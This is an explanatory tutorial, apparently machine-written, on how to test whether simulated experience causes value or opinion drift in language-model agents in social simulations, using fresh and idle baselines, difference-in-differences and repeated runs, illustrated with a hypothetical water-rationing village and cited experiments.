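# How to test whether simulated experience caused value drift in AI agents

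## Value drift, simulated experience and the rival explanations

A simulated society is a computer program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes what a group of characters do and say as they live together for days or weeks of simulated time. Social scientists use such programs to study conflict, cooperation and the spread of opinion. Some researchers ask the characters about their values at the start and again at the end. A character who favoured sharing on the first day may favour hoarding on the thirtieth, a change called value drift. The character's experiences may have caused it, but so could several other things, and telling them apart takes controlled comparisons.

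An agent is a language model that a program runs repeatedly with a prompt, a memory and a set of possible actions. Its base model is the underlying trained model. The harness around the model consists of the prompts, the memory system, the engine that produces events, the scheduling and the scoring. A persona prompt is text that gives an agent a character, a history or a set of values. A world is one complete run of the society, with all its agents.

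### How an agent gets through a day

Many later systems borrow their design from *Generative Agents* (2023), which describes a small simulated town called Smallville. Each agent there begins as a paragraph of text. John Lin's paragraph describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, and says that his wife teaches at a college and his son studies music theory. The harness splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each phrase as one of John's first memories.

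At each step of simulated time, the harness records what the agent can perceive, using plain sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty", and adds each sentence, with its time, to a list called the memory stream. The list soon becomes too long for the prompt, so the harness scores every memory on recency, importance and relevance. The recency score is multiplied by 0.995 for each simulated hour since the harness last retrieved the memory. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigned when the memory was new; for example, cleaning a room got a 2 and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. To calculate it, the harness turns both texts into lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them. The harness rescales each score to run from 0 to 1, adds the three with equal weight,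 and puts the highest-scoring memories into the prompt until no more fit.

The harness can now assemble the prompt. *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) prints its prompt in full. Its 25 agents live in a desert without enough water for everyone. At each turn, the model receives the agent's original identity profile, its current profile, its water and other supplies, what it can see nearby, its messages, the result of its last action and its present intention. The model also gets an index of everything the agent has noted down, instead of scored memories, and can ask for individual entries.

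The model's reply serves as the agent's action. In Smallville, the reply is a free-form sentence ("Isabella Rodriguez is checking her emails") that the game engine turns into movement. In the desert, it is one of eight verbs, including talk, trade, consume and attack, and the engine determines who gets the water.

The last part of the cycle is reflection, which creates new memories from old ones. In Smallville, reflection starts when the importance scores of recent events total more than 150, which happened two or three times per simulated day. The harness sends the model the 100 latest memories and prompts it for three high-level questions they could answer. It then retrieves memories relevant to each question and prompts the model for insights. In one example, notes about library visits and a research paper led to the conclusion that the agent Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research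 on gentrification. The harness stores these conclusions in the memory stream with the raw observations, and later reflections can build on them. An agent's judgement about itself from day 3 can therefore appear in a prompt on day 20 and lead to another judgement about itself.

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the whole loop as two equations. Without their terms for goals and rewards they read:

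aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ))

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Here t is the time step, xₜ is what the agent perceives, Mₜ is its memory, R is the retrieval rule, π is the language model, and aₜ is the action. U is the rule that updates memory, and oₜ is what the environment returns after the action.

### Where a change can be stored

M has a time subscript and π does not because the language model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay frozen for the whole run in both Smallville and the desert. The model also keeps nothing from one call to the next, so anything that lasts from day 1 to day 30 must be in text (memories, reflections, an edited profile) or in the state of the world (the level in the tank, who has died). Any drift must therefore come from changes in the text or the world. If a frozen model received exactly the same prompt on day 30 as on day 1, its answers would come from the same probability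 distribution.

Text alone can change an agent's behaviour a great deal. The clearest measurements come from agents doing set tasks, and they measure accuracy instead of values. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran an agent that answers questions about hospital records and varied only what went into its memory. With a fixed memory, it got 16.89% right. Accuracy fell to 13.04% when the agent stored everything it did, and rose to 38.86% when it stored only answers that had proved correct. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to imitation. An agent that retrieves a record resembling its current task tends to produce a similar output, so it repeats a stored mistake and then stores the repetition. An agent in a simulated village could repeat and store a harsh decision in the same way, though their experiments did not test this.

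Other agents do change their weights. *ENGRAM* (2026) classifies systems by this difference. SEAL writes its own training material and updates its weights on it, while Memento learns from stored cases and leaves the model unchanged. Changes in weights are harder to undo. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), models that trained themselves on one domain after another progressively lost ability in the medical domains they had learned earlier. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that extra safety training raised the rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75% in a model that had become less safe after self-training, but did not restore its original rate. Deleting such an agent's notes would not reverse the change in its weights. When weights are frozen, an experimenter can delete, swap or rewrite everything the agent retains from its past, and most of the controls for value drift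 depend on that.

### Measuring drift without adding to it

Researchers score an agent's values with a value probe, a fixed set of questions or choices. Value drift is an observed change in an agent's probe scores between two points of a run, whatever its cause. Ng and colleagues use a different measure, which compares an agent's first identity profile with the version it has since written for itself. They also limit what they infer from it, saying that a difference does not by itself show a lasting value in the model or a change in conduct.

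Interviewing an agent also adds to its experience. If the harness questions the running agent, the questions and answers enter its memory, and an agent that said on day 10 that it opposes sharing can retrieve that statement on day 11. Early practice allowed this. *Lyfe Agents* (2023) describes interviewing an agent before and after a simulation, with its memory updating between questions. Questioning a copy avoids the problem. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) duplicated each agent's current state, put their attitude questions to the duplicate and let the original carry on. They did this 46,240 times. The interview command in *GOD* (2026), a control room for agent societies, only partly solves the problem. It leaves the simulated environment alone, but recent questions remain part of the context for the next answer.

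*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) shows how much a single question can disturb a model, though it studied states such as wellbeing and boredom, not values, in eight fairly small models. It read each state from the model's internal activity. Asking for a rating moved that reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from where it was after an ordinary next message, and asking about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far. The models' ratings also tracked the state after the question much better than the state before it. Questioning a copy of the agent therefore protects the run from the question, but it cannot guarantee that the answer describes the agent as it was before it was asked.

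### A fall of 12 points and the causal question

In an invented example, twenty agents live in a village that rations water for 30 simulated days. The harness copies each agent before the first day and after the last, and gives each copy a value probe that scores support for sharing from 0 to 100. The average score falls from 70 to 58.

That is value drift of minus 12 points, but it does not show that rationing caused the drift, because there is no matching village without water rationing to compare against. The causal question is how the agents' scores after these events differ from the scores they would have had without them.

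Statisticians have a notation for such questions that goes back, as *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) recounts, to Jerzy Neyman's work on randomised experiments in the 1920s. Let i stand for one agent. Write Yᵢ(1) for its probe score on day 30 if the village rations water, and Yᵢ(0) for its score on day 30 if the village does not. These are its potential outcomes. The causal effect of rationing on agent i is

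τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

Drift is a different subtraction. With Bᵢ for the agent's score before day 1, the drift in the rationed village is Dᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Bᵢ, and a line of algebra connects the two:

Dᵢ = [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)] + [Yᵢ(0) − Bᵢ]

The first bracket is the effect of the events, and the second is the change that would have happened without them. The experimenter has observed an average of 70 for B and 58 for Y(1), but knows nothing about Y(0). Rationing would account for the whole 12-point fall in the average if the unrationed village had stayed at 70, and for none of it if that village had also ended at 58. Measuring how much each cause contributed requires several controls used together.

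Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for a person, since the same person cannot both live through a drought and not live through it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Simulation seems to remove this problem. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that it does for simulated survey respondents, because the same subject can answer a question once with the economic news in the prompt and once without it.

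This is nearly right for a single survey answer, but less so for a village. Language models usually pick their words by a weighted random draw, and 30 days contain many draws, so the rationed and unrationed runs differ by chance as well as because of the water rationing. The target therefore has to be an average over many worlds, calculated as the expected score with rationing minus the expected score without it. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which built 30 simulated versions of classic social experiments, also warns that agents who share a world influence one another, so the whole group is one experimental unit. Twenty villagers in one village therefore count as a single observation.

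The phrase "without these events" also needs a definition. The alternative could be a village with an ordinary water supply, one with unlimited water, or one where nothing happens, and each gives a different Y(0) and possibly a different effect. Zheng and colleagues' rule is to change one chosen factor and let its consequences follow. If rationing leads to queues and queues lead to quarrels, the quarrels are part of the effect, and holding them constant would leave that part unmeasured.

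### The rival explanations

Chance, rather than living through a shortage, could have caused the fall from 70 to 58. In one run, a villager might happen to accuse a neighbour of theft on day 2, and relations in the village worsen as the story spreads. In another run under the same rules, nobody makes the accusation. Small random differences like this compound because every decision shapes later ones and other agents' reactions, so Abdurahman and colleagues ran each of their conditions ten times.

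The persona prompt is another possible explanation. For example, a villager's prompt might describe a hard bargainer, but the model might answer the first probe in its usual obliging voice and take on the role only as the days pass. Its score would then fall towards a value that the prompt had specified from the start. Such a mismatch was common in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026), which gave 1,200 personas value profiles drawn from the World Values Survey and had them debate topics such as water limits for farmers. More than half did not express their assigned values at the outset, while only 2 to 7% drifted over repeated conversations. A first score is therefore an unreliable measure of the values the persona prompt prescribes.

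The harness could also explain the drift, since a memory system that keeps the quarrels and drops the gifts will make any month look grim. The reflection message in *MICROVERSE* is a real concern because it shows the agent its original and current profiles and prompts it to decide whether to change. Ng and colleagues concede that showing both profiles may imply that change is expected, even though the message also includes a statement that most reflections change nothing. They varied how much important memory had to build up before a reflection, and kept the cost of water the same. At a threshold of 40, five of the 25 agents rewrote their identity within 40 steps; at 150, one did. Each threshold was run only once, so the exact counts mean little, but the threshold clearly controls how often an agent gets the chance to change. The harness of Atif and colleagues goes further, since its summary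 of each conversation has an entry for the agent's change of stance and another for the estimated effect on its values, and both go into later prompts.

Finally, the base model may have fixed tendencies that appear whatever the events. Perhaps its answers grow more guarded as the prompt fills up, and thirty days of flower shows would also have ended on 58. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes a similar pull towards an "average persona" and attributes it to training that rewards common expressions over rare ones. In the desert simulation, a few ruthless characters adopted rules that protect others, and Ng and colleagues cannot say whether scarcity, the prompts or the model's training in helpfulness was responsible. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) mixed several base models in one social network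 and found that the engagement an agent received depended more on its base model than on its persona. Engagement is not a value, but the result shows that an agent's apparent character can come largely from its base model.

In the algebra above, a persona that emerges late, a leading reflection question and a habit from training all belong mainly in the second bracket, the change that would have happened anyway. The distortion from a memory system that keeps only quarrels belongs partly in the first bracket, because rationing gives the system more quarrels to keep. That part counts as an effect of the events, though it might vanish under different software. Of the four rival explanations, only chance averages out over repeated runs. The others shift every run in the same direction, so a hundred rationed villages could all show the same fall without revealing its cause.

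## Comparing experienced agents with fresh and idle ones

The easiest way to study value drift is to question an agent before and after a run and report the difference, as with the village's fall from 70 to 58. This design has no second village for comparison, so it can't show whether the change would have happened anyway.

### A before-and-after experiment

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, ran such a design on several leading models. Their subjects were ordinary AI assistants without personas, and the outcomes were opinions on moral, safety and political questions. They write a shift in belief as

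p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

where x is a question, y is the model's answer, c is the text that has accumulated in the prompt, and ∅ marks a prompt with no such text. The weights stay frozen throughout. The empty prompt is the baseline. Its counterpart in a simulated society is a fresh agent, which has the same model and prompts as the experienced agent but no accumulated memory.

Between the two sets of questions, each model did one of four tasks. In the debate task, two models that disagreed argued for ten rounds. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to change another model's mind by an assigned method, such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. In the reading task, a model read and summarised up to 80,000 words of a political text, such as Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind* or Marx's *Capital*. In the research task, a model searched the web for material on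 the same texts.

Geng and colleagues scored stated beliefs by having the model choose between two opposed statements. They scored behaviour with tasks such as one where the model acts as a border officer and must admit or refuse a traveller without documents. A second model then judges which political position the decision reflects. The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, then the percentage of behaviours that changed.

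| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
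| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

Geng and colleagues did not ask any model the same questions twice with nothing in between, and they did not have any model read 80,000 words on an unrelated topic such as gardening. Each percentage therefore combines changes caused by the debate or the book with changes that would have occurred on a second asking or after any long text.

A large share of answers can change when a model is asked the same questions again. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, measured this for policy opinions, with six models playing Korean citizens. When they repeated the survey, 16% of answers changed, ranging from 5 to 30% across the models. They ran the models at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model pick its most likely word each time. The figure does not carry over to other models and questions.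 Still, a rate that high would be enough to explain GPT-5's 13.5% change after reading, but not its 54.7% change after debate.

Geng and colleagues tested their reading results for significance. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by the first author, Jiayi Geng, cites p-values below 0.05 as a sign that the shifts are systematic and not noise. But the test compared the share of changed answers with zero. That share can't be negative, and random flips alone would raise it above zero, so a model with no lasting shift could pass. The share of answers that change when the model is simply asked again would have been a fairer baseline.

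The choice of debate questions may add to the problem through regression to the mean. The experimenters picked questions on which the two models had disagreed at the start. If a model's answer to a question is unsteady, the question can be picked because of a chance disagreement, and the model's next answer will then often match the other model's, as if the debate had changed it.

Other results in the same experiment are harder to attribute to noise, and they show that the content of the reading matters, at least for Grok 4. On a scale from 0 to 100, its ratings moved by 54.7 points after *The Conservative Mind* and by 56.3 after *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, but by no more than 1.2 points after any of the seven progressive texts. The questions were re-asked in the same way after every text, so re-asking cannot explain the gap. Part of the gap may exist because the models already leaned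 progressive and had less room to move that way. For conservative texts, the shift also grew as the model read more, from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens (word fragments).

Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour looks quite different. Between 23 and 33% of its actions changed after it read any one of the 14 texts. Unsteady answers would produce a similar rate for every text, and asking the same questions again would easily have shown whether they were the cause.

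Geng and colleagues blanked out the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic, and on a set of ten topics Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts. They conclude that a text's broad framing affects the answers more than its statements on the topic do. But Grok 4 also changed 53 to 83% of its answers after reading progressive texts with sentences blanked out in the same way. Only a text of the same length with no political framing could have shown how much of the change came from framing and how much from length.

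### Fresh agents

The village's starting score of 70 comes from a fresh agent at day 0. The harness needs to give the same probe to several copies of that agent to measure how much scores vary without any simulated experience. A later change in score counts as drift only if it exceeds that variation.

The size of this scatter can change what a result means. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) reports an experiment in which copies of one model answered a ten-item personality questionnaire before and after 30 rounds of talk about how to divide a budget. Other copies answered twice with no conversations in between. Each copy's drift is the sum of its absolute changes on five traits, so it can range from 0 to 20. Personality answers are not values, but drift in values can be calculated the same way.

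GLM-4.7-Flash, one of the smaller models in the experiment, drifted by 4.26 and 4.45 after conversations in the two budget scenarios, the most of the five models compared. But copies that had talked to nobody drifted by 4.15, and random answers would give 5.67, so the model was close to guessing each time. Subtracting the drift of those copies leaves only 0.11 and 0.30. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash drifted by 3.20 and 2.98, but its copies that had talked to nobody drifted by only 1.55 and 1.69, so about half its drift remains after subtraction. Before-and-after scores alone would have wrongly ranked GLM-4.7-Flash as more affected by the conversations than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

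Such subtractions are only approximate when drift is measured as absolute change, because random movements up and down add together instead of cancelling. Zheng, Luo and Luu addressed this for their main model, Qwen3-122B, by questioning the saved agents again at temperature 0. The silent copies then gave identical answers both times, so their drift was zero. The copies that had talked still differed from them by 1.23 and 1.09. A village study can avoid this problem by keeping the sign of each change, as the sharing score does.

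Questioning the fresh agent on the same day as the experienced one, through the same service, guards against mistaking a model update for drift. Companies update the models behind their services, sometimes without changing the name. In the same experiment, some DeepSeek runs with conversation recorded different model names from the matching runs without it, and the experimenters do not treat that comparison as a verified test of one version.

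A stricter baseline is a fresh agent given the final day's prompt. By day 30, the date, the water tank level, the neighbours in view and the supplies in the prompt have changed, as well as the memories. The experimenter takes the last prompt, removes all the text the agent has accumulated, restores the original profile and then gives the probe. If this agent scores 67, three points of the fall come from its present situation or the wording around it, because they appear in an agent with no past. The other nine points, from 67 down to 58, depend on the accumulated text.

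This baseline can remove too much. If the last prompt shows a nearly empty tank, the fresh agent reacts to rationing without having lived through it. A researcher who wants to know what memories do should subtract that three-point reaction, but one who wants the whole effect of rationing may need to keep it. The baseline can also remove too little, because a prompt without memories is much shorter than the experienced agent's, and any effect of that difference in length remains. Matching the length requires giving the fresh agent filler memory, which is irrelevant text of the same length and format as the real memories.

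### Idle agents and the subtraction

Neither kind of fresh agent has lived through any simulated time. An idle agent has: the harness runs it for the same 30 days and surveys it as often, without the events under study. For the village, this means a second village with the same characters and an ordinary water supply. Suppose its average starts at 70 and ends at 64. The effect of rationing is then the drift in the rationed village minus the drift in the idle one:

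(58 − 70) − (64 − 70) = −12 − (−6) = −6

This is called a difference in differences. The idle village lets us estimate the missing Y(0), the score without rationing, and by that estimate half of the fall would have happened anyway.

The idle village controls for the effects of 30 ordinary days on an agent. The agent's memory fills up, surveys repeat, reflections build on earlier reflections, and a character that was faint on day 1 may become established by day 10. These changes happen in both villages, so they cancel out when one village's results are subtracted from the other's. The idle village can't correct for a persona that the agent never adopted, because both villages then contain the wrong characters. Atif and colleagues found that most such failures show within the first two conversations.

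The 12-point drop can be split into three points from the final prompt, three from the passing of time and six from rationing only if the final prompt lowers scores for reasons the two villages share, such as the date or the wording. If the fresh agent scored 67 because its prompt showed an empty tank, those three points are part of the effect of rationing and don't apply to the idle village, whose tank was full. Giving the idle village's last prompt to one more fresh agent can tell these cases apart. A score near 67 would suggest that something the villages share caused the three-point drop, while a score near 70 would suggest that the empty tank did.

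The idle run must match the experienced run in everything except the events, which is difficult when the events also change how often agents reflect. In a harness like Smallville's, agents reflect after gathering enough important memories, so agents in a quiet village reflect less often than agents living under rationing. Comparing the two runs therefore combines the effect of rationing with the effect of extra reflection. The extra reflection is a real consequence of the events under that software, but researchers studying whether hardship changes values would want to know how much of the result comes from it. An idle run with reflections on the same schedule as the experienced run would show this.

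Small differences in the prompts can have a larger effect than the experience being tested. Jang and colleagues added one line to each agent's first speaking prompt, restating the side the agent had chosen. Over three rounds of debate, 48% of agents running on GPT-6-sol changed sides without that line, and none did with it. If the harness reminded agents of their starting views in an idle village but not in a rationed one, the comparison could show a large effect of rationing even if rationing had none.

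The subtraction also assumes that the ordinary drift of six points would have been the same size under rationing, which may not hold, particularly near the end of a scale. If the idle village had fallen to 5 out of 100, rationing could not have lowered scores much further, so the difference would be small however strongly the agents reacted. With only one village in each condition, chance alone could also produce six points, so the comparison needs repeated worlds.

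### Surveyed as often, without peers

Researchers can also give an agent the same number of surveys with no other agents present. The difference between this agent and one with other agents present measures the effect of those agents. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) used this baseline with six models, and it changed the results greatly.

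Their agents discussed government subsidies for electric cars, so the experiment measured a policy opinion, not a value. Each society had ten agents running on the same model. Each agent had a one-sentence persona, such as a rural mechanic sceptical of electric cars, and the ten starting opinions were spread evenly from −0.8 (against subsidies) to +0.8 (in favour). In each of 20 rounds, every agent read the others' latest statements, wrote a new one and then rated six claims from 1 to 7. The harness combined these ratings into one opinion score between −1 and +1. Half the claims favoured subsidies and half opposed them, so an agent that agreed with everything scored zero. The experimenters ran each model's society five times.

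The standard deviation of each society's ten opinions measures how far apart its agents are. It started at 0.47. In the no-discussion control, agents kept the same personas, questions and number of rounds, and could still see their own earlier answers, but they neither read nor wrote statements.

In the table, the change over the run is the before-and-after result, and the effect of discussion is the final spread with discussion minus the final spread without it. The experimenters report the final spread without discussion for GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 5. For the other four models, it can be calculated from the differences they report.

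| Model | Final spread with discussion | Final spread without | Change over the run with discussion | Effect of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 | −0.13 | −0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 | −0.11 | +0.09 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 | −0.26 | −0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | −0.31 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 | −0.35 | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.39 | −0.08 |

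Discussion had almost no effect on the spread among Claude Opus 5's agents. The spread fell from 0.47 to 0.16 in the runs with discussion, and from 0.47 to 0.14 in the runs where the agents never heard one another. The difference between the two changes is (0.16 − 0.47) − (0.14 − 0.47) = −0.31 + 0.33 = +0.02. Someone who saw only the runs with discussion would wrongly conclude that talking had brought the agents together.

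For GPT-4.1, the before-and-after comparison makes the opposite error and understates the effect of discussion. Its agents ended at 0.34, a modest fall that suggests discussion did little. But without discussion, they moved apart to 0.60. Discussion therefore made a difference of 0.26, the largest of any model, and the before-and-after result shows only half of it. For Claude Sonnet 5, the two comparisons differ even in sign, because the agents grew closer over the run but would have grown closer still without discussion.

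The experimenters used three to five runs per condition, so the smaller differences, such as 0.02, could easily be chance. Spread also doesn't measure which position the agents ended up holding. Two societies can both finish at 0.15, one gathered around support for subsidies and the other around opposition, and that difference matters a great deal in a study of value drift. A repeat on the four-day working week ranked the models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The published figures for that topic cover only runs with discussion, so they replicate the before-and-after result but don't show that the effects of discussion would keep their order.

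The near-zero result for Opus 5 is also weaker than it looks because its agents converged so much without discussion that there was little disagreement left for discussion to remove. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also ran agents with more committed personas, five for subsidies and five against, including a climate scientist who regards subsidies as a moral necessity. Without discussion, all of these Opus 5 agents were still on their assigned side after 20 rounds, so there was disagreement that discussion could reduce. When the agents did discuss, 60% were still on their assigned side after 20 rounds.

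| Model, committed personas | Kept side with discussion | Kept side without | Average movement with discussion | Average movement without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 100% | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 100% | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 100% | 0.51 | 0.26 |

So the same model appears unaffected by discussion when given one set of personas and highly responsive to it when given another. A baseline measured with one set of personas therefore cannot be used for a different set, even if the model and topic are the same.

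The share of Opus 5 agents that kept their side fell from 100% without discussion to 60% with it, but only 20% crossed to the other side. The other 20% presumably finished exactly on the midpoint, which belongs to neither side. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues describe committed personas as intrinsically stable, yet even without discussion the Opus 5 agents moved by 0.26 on average, an eighth of the whole scale. They all kept their side because they had started far enough from the middle. Counting sides does not capture this movement, which discussion roughly doubled.

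### Writing as an experience of its own

Agents in the no-discussion control do not read what others write, and they write nothing themselves apart from their survey answers. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues say that the control therefore cannot isolate the effect of exposure to peers. An agent that writes 20 statements has filled its own history with arguments, and might shift even if nobody replied.

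Jang and colleagues tested this with a "sealed monologue," in which an agent writes as many statements as it would in a debate but sees only its own. In their debates, six agents, three on each side of a policy question, spoke once in each of three rounds. Across the six models, 41 to 50% of agents changed sides in debates and 39 to 44% in monologues. In five of the six models, the average number of agents on each side at the end was nearly the same in both conditions. When agents repeated the survey without writing anything, the groups stayed close to their original even split. Most of the movement that looked like persuasion therefore also occurred when agents wrote only to themselves.

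The personality experiment by Zheng, Luo and Luu has a similar arm. Each solitary agent wrote three private texts per round, so that the number of calls to the model matched the social runs. The three arms drifted as follows on Qwen3-122B:

| Arm | Community grant | Workforce budget |
|---|---|---|
| Answered twice, no writing | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Wrote alone for 30 rounds | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Talked with others for 30 rounds | 1.68 | 1.63 |

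About three-quarters of the extra drift in the social runs also appeared in solitude. The remaining gaps, 0.23 and 0.20, could be due to chance (p = 0.14 and 0.39), with only eight social runs and five solitary ones per scenario. The solitary arm may overstate the effect of writing alone, because one of its three prompts told the agent to reconsider its reasoning from another angle and a second asked it to report any change in its view. The experimenters also didn't match the amount of text, because they had no record of it for the social runs.

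A result from Jang and colleagues suggests why writing has such a strong effect. They showed agents an argument against their current position and varied only the label saying whose it was. Depending on the model, 81 to 93% of agents moved to the argument's side when it was labelled as their own last statement, compared with 10 to 57% when it was labelled as another participant's. Text that a model takes to be its own seems to influence it much more than text from another participant, though the experiment does not settle whether the cause is a tendency to stay consistent, self-persuasion or something else in the prompt.

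Peers still affect agents in ways that averages can hide. Jang and colleagues ran each monologue twice to measure how much identical runs differ by chance, then compared the monologues with the debates group by group. With GPT-6-sol, the final number of supporters differed between monologue and debate by 0.32 agents per group more than it did between repeated monologues. The debate produced more supporters than the monologue in some groups and fewer in others, so the average barely changed. Zheng, Luo and Luu found that over 30 rounds, agents who talked within separate groups came to use more of the same words as their own group, while solitary agents did not.

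When arms start from different scores, the comparison has to use each arm's own starting point. Jang and colleagues modelled 498 agents on respondents to a 2017 South Korean poll about whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. With GPT-6-luna, support for resuming fell from 63.3 to 45.0% over the debate, and from 68.1 to 47.6% over the monologue. The agents and questions were the same in both arms, but the starting figures differ because these models give different answers when surveyed repeatedly. If we compare only the endpoints, debate seems to have lowered support by 2.6 points relative to the monologue, but if we compare the falls of 18.3 and 20.5 points, it seems to have raised support by 2.2. The effect is too small to claim, because its sign depends on which comparison we use.

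Quarrels in the water queue are part of the effect of rationing, so an experimenter who wants to measure the whole effect should compare the village with the idle village, where agents also have neighbours, rather than with agents who have no peers. To learn how much of the six-point fall depends on the neighbours, the experimenter needs two more arms in which each agent lives alone and writes as much as a villager would, one with rationing and one without. If rationing also lowers the solitary agents' support for sharing by about six points, the shortage can have this effect without quarrels. If it doesn't lower their support at all, the fall in the village depends on the neighbours.

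## Repeating runs to measure random variation

The estimate that rationing lowered support for sharing by six points came from one rationed village and one idle village, so the difference could be due to chance. Checking this requires running each arm (experimental condition) several times.

### Where chance enters a run

The program draws each token at random according to the probabilities that the model assigns. Higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn.

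Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make runs identical in practice, though in theory it should. The computers that serve a model add up long lists of rounded numbers, and the total depends slightly on the order of addition. That order can vary with the hardware and with how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the totals can change which one the program picks.

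Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much variation remains at temperature 0. Their agents fixed software bugs, and they measured the share of tasks solved, not values. They combined three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the same 500 tasks, for 60,000 attempts. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature 0 never reduced the variation. For example, Qwen3-32B in one harness at temperature 0 solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2% in its best.

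Temperature 0 can also change the behaviour under study. In the simpler harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature but 20.4% at temperature 0. A village run at temperature 0 would still need repeats, and its agents might behave differently from those the researcher wanted to study.

The harness adds random events of its own. In the simulated job market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026), the harness draws the jobs on offer in each round, varies their budgets and adds noise to the ranking of bidders. Chiu and colleagues therefore averaged their comparison of language models over ten runs. Timing can also affect results if a program sends many requests at once, because the agent whose reply arrives first may get the last of a shared resource, such as water. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) proposes a reporting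 standard under which researchers would state whether the order of calls is fixed and how they handled randomness on the model provider's side.

A seed is the number that fixes a program's sequence of random draws. Reusing a seed can reproduce a simulation's weather and job listings, but it doesn't control the arithmetic on a company's servers, so two runs with the same seed can still diverge.

The last random draw is the cast of characters. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) simulated a technology forum in which every new user gets a random age, education, political leaning and set of interests. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran one cast of 50 characters ten times from an identical start. Repeating one cast shows how much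 that cast's history can vary. Drawing new casts also shows whether a result holds for other characters, which it may not. When Alisch and colleagues switched to personas built from survey respondents, the agents formed larger cliques and more lasting pairs. A researcher who wants to generalise beyond one particular drought can also draw the events at random.

### How an accident becomes a history

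Most random choices of words make no difference, but some change what the agent does next, and the result then stays in every later prompt. Bjarnason and colleagues traced one such case at temperature 0. Two runs of the same repair task produced identical reasoning for 93 tokens. At token 94 they diverged: one run planned to search for a piece of code, and the other planned to check the source files. The first run then searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

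Luck on one of the 500 repair tasks cannot affect another, so much of it averages out. In a village, a chance event can influence later ones through memory and conversation. Suppose that on day 3 a villager, Maria, is equally likely to lend her neighbour water or refuse, and happens to refuse. The harness stores a note that she refused because supplies were short. When another neighbour asks on day 5, the harness retrieves the note because the situation is similar, and the model writes a second refusal consistent with the first. The model then writes a reflection that Maria puts her own household first. By day 30 her score for sharing has dropped, and her memory contains a complete and sensible account of how the shortage changed her, even though the first refusal was chance.

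In another run of the same village, Maria lends the water on day 3 and becomes known for her generosity, and the transcript contains an equally sensible account of how hardship brought people together. The model wrote a reason for each action after random sampling had settled which way the action would go, so reading either transcript closely would not reveal the role of chance, and the experimenter has to run the village again to see it.

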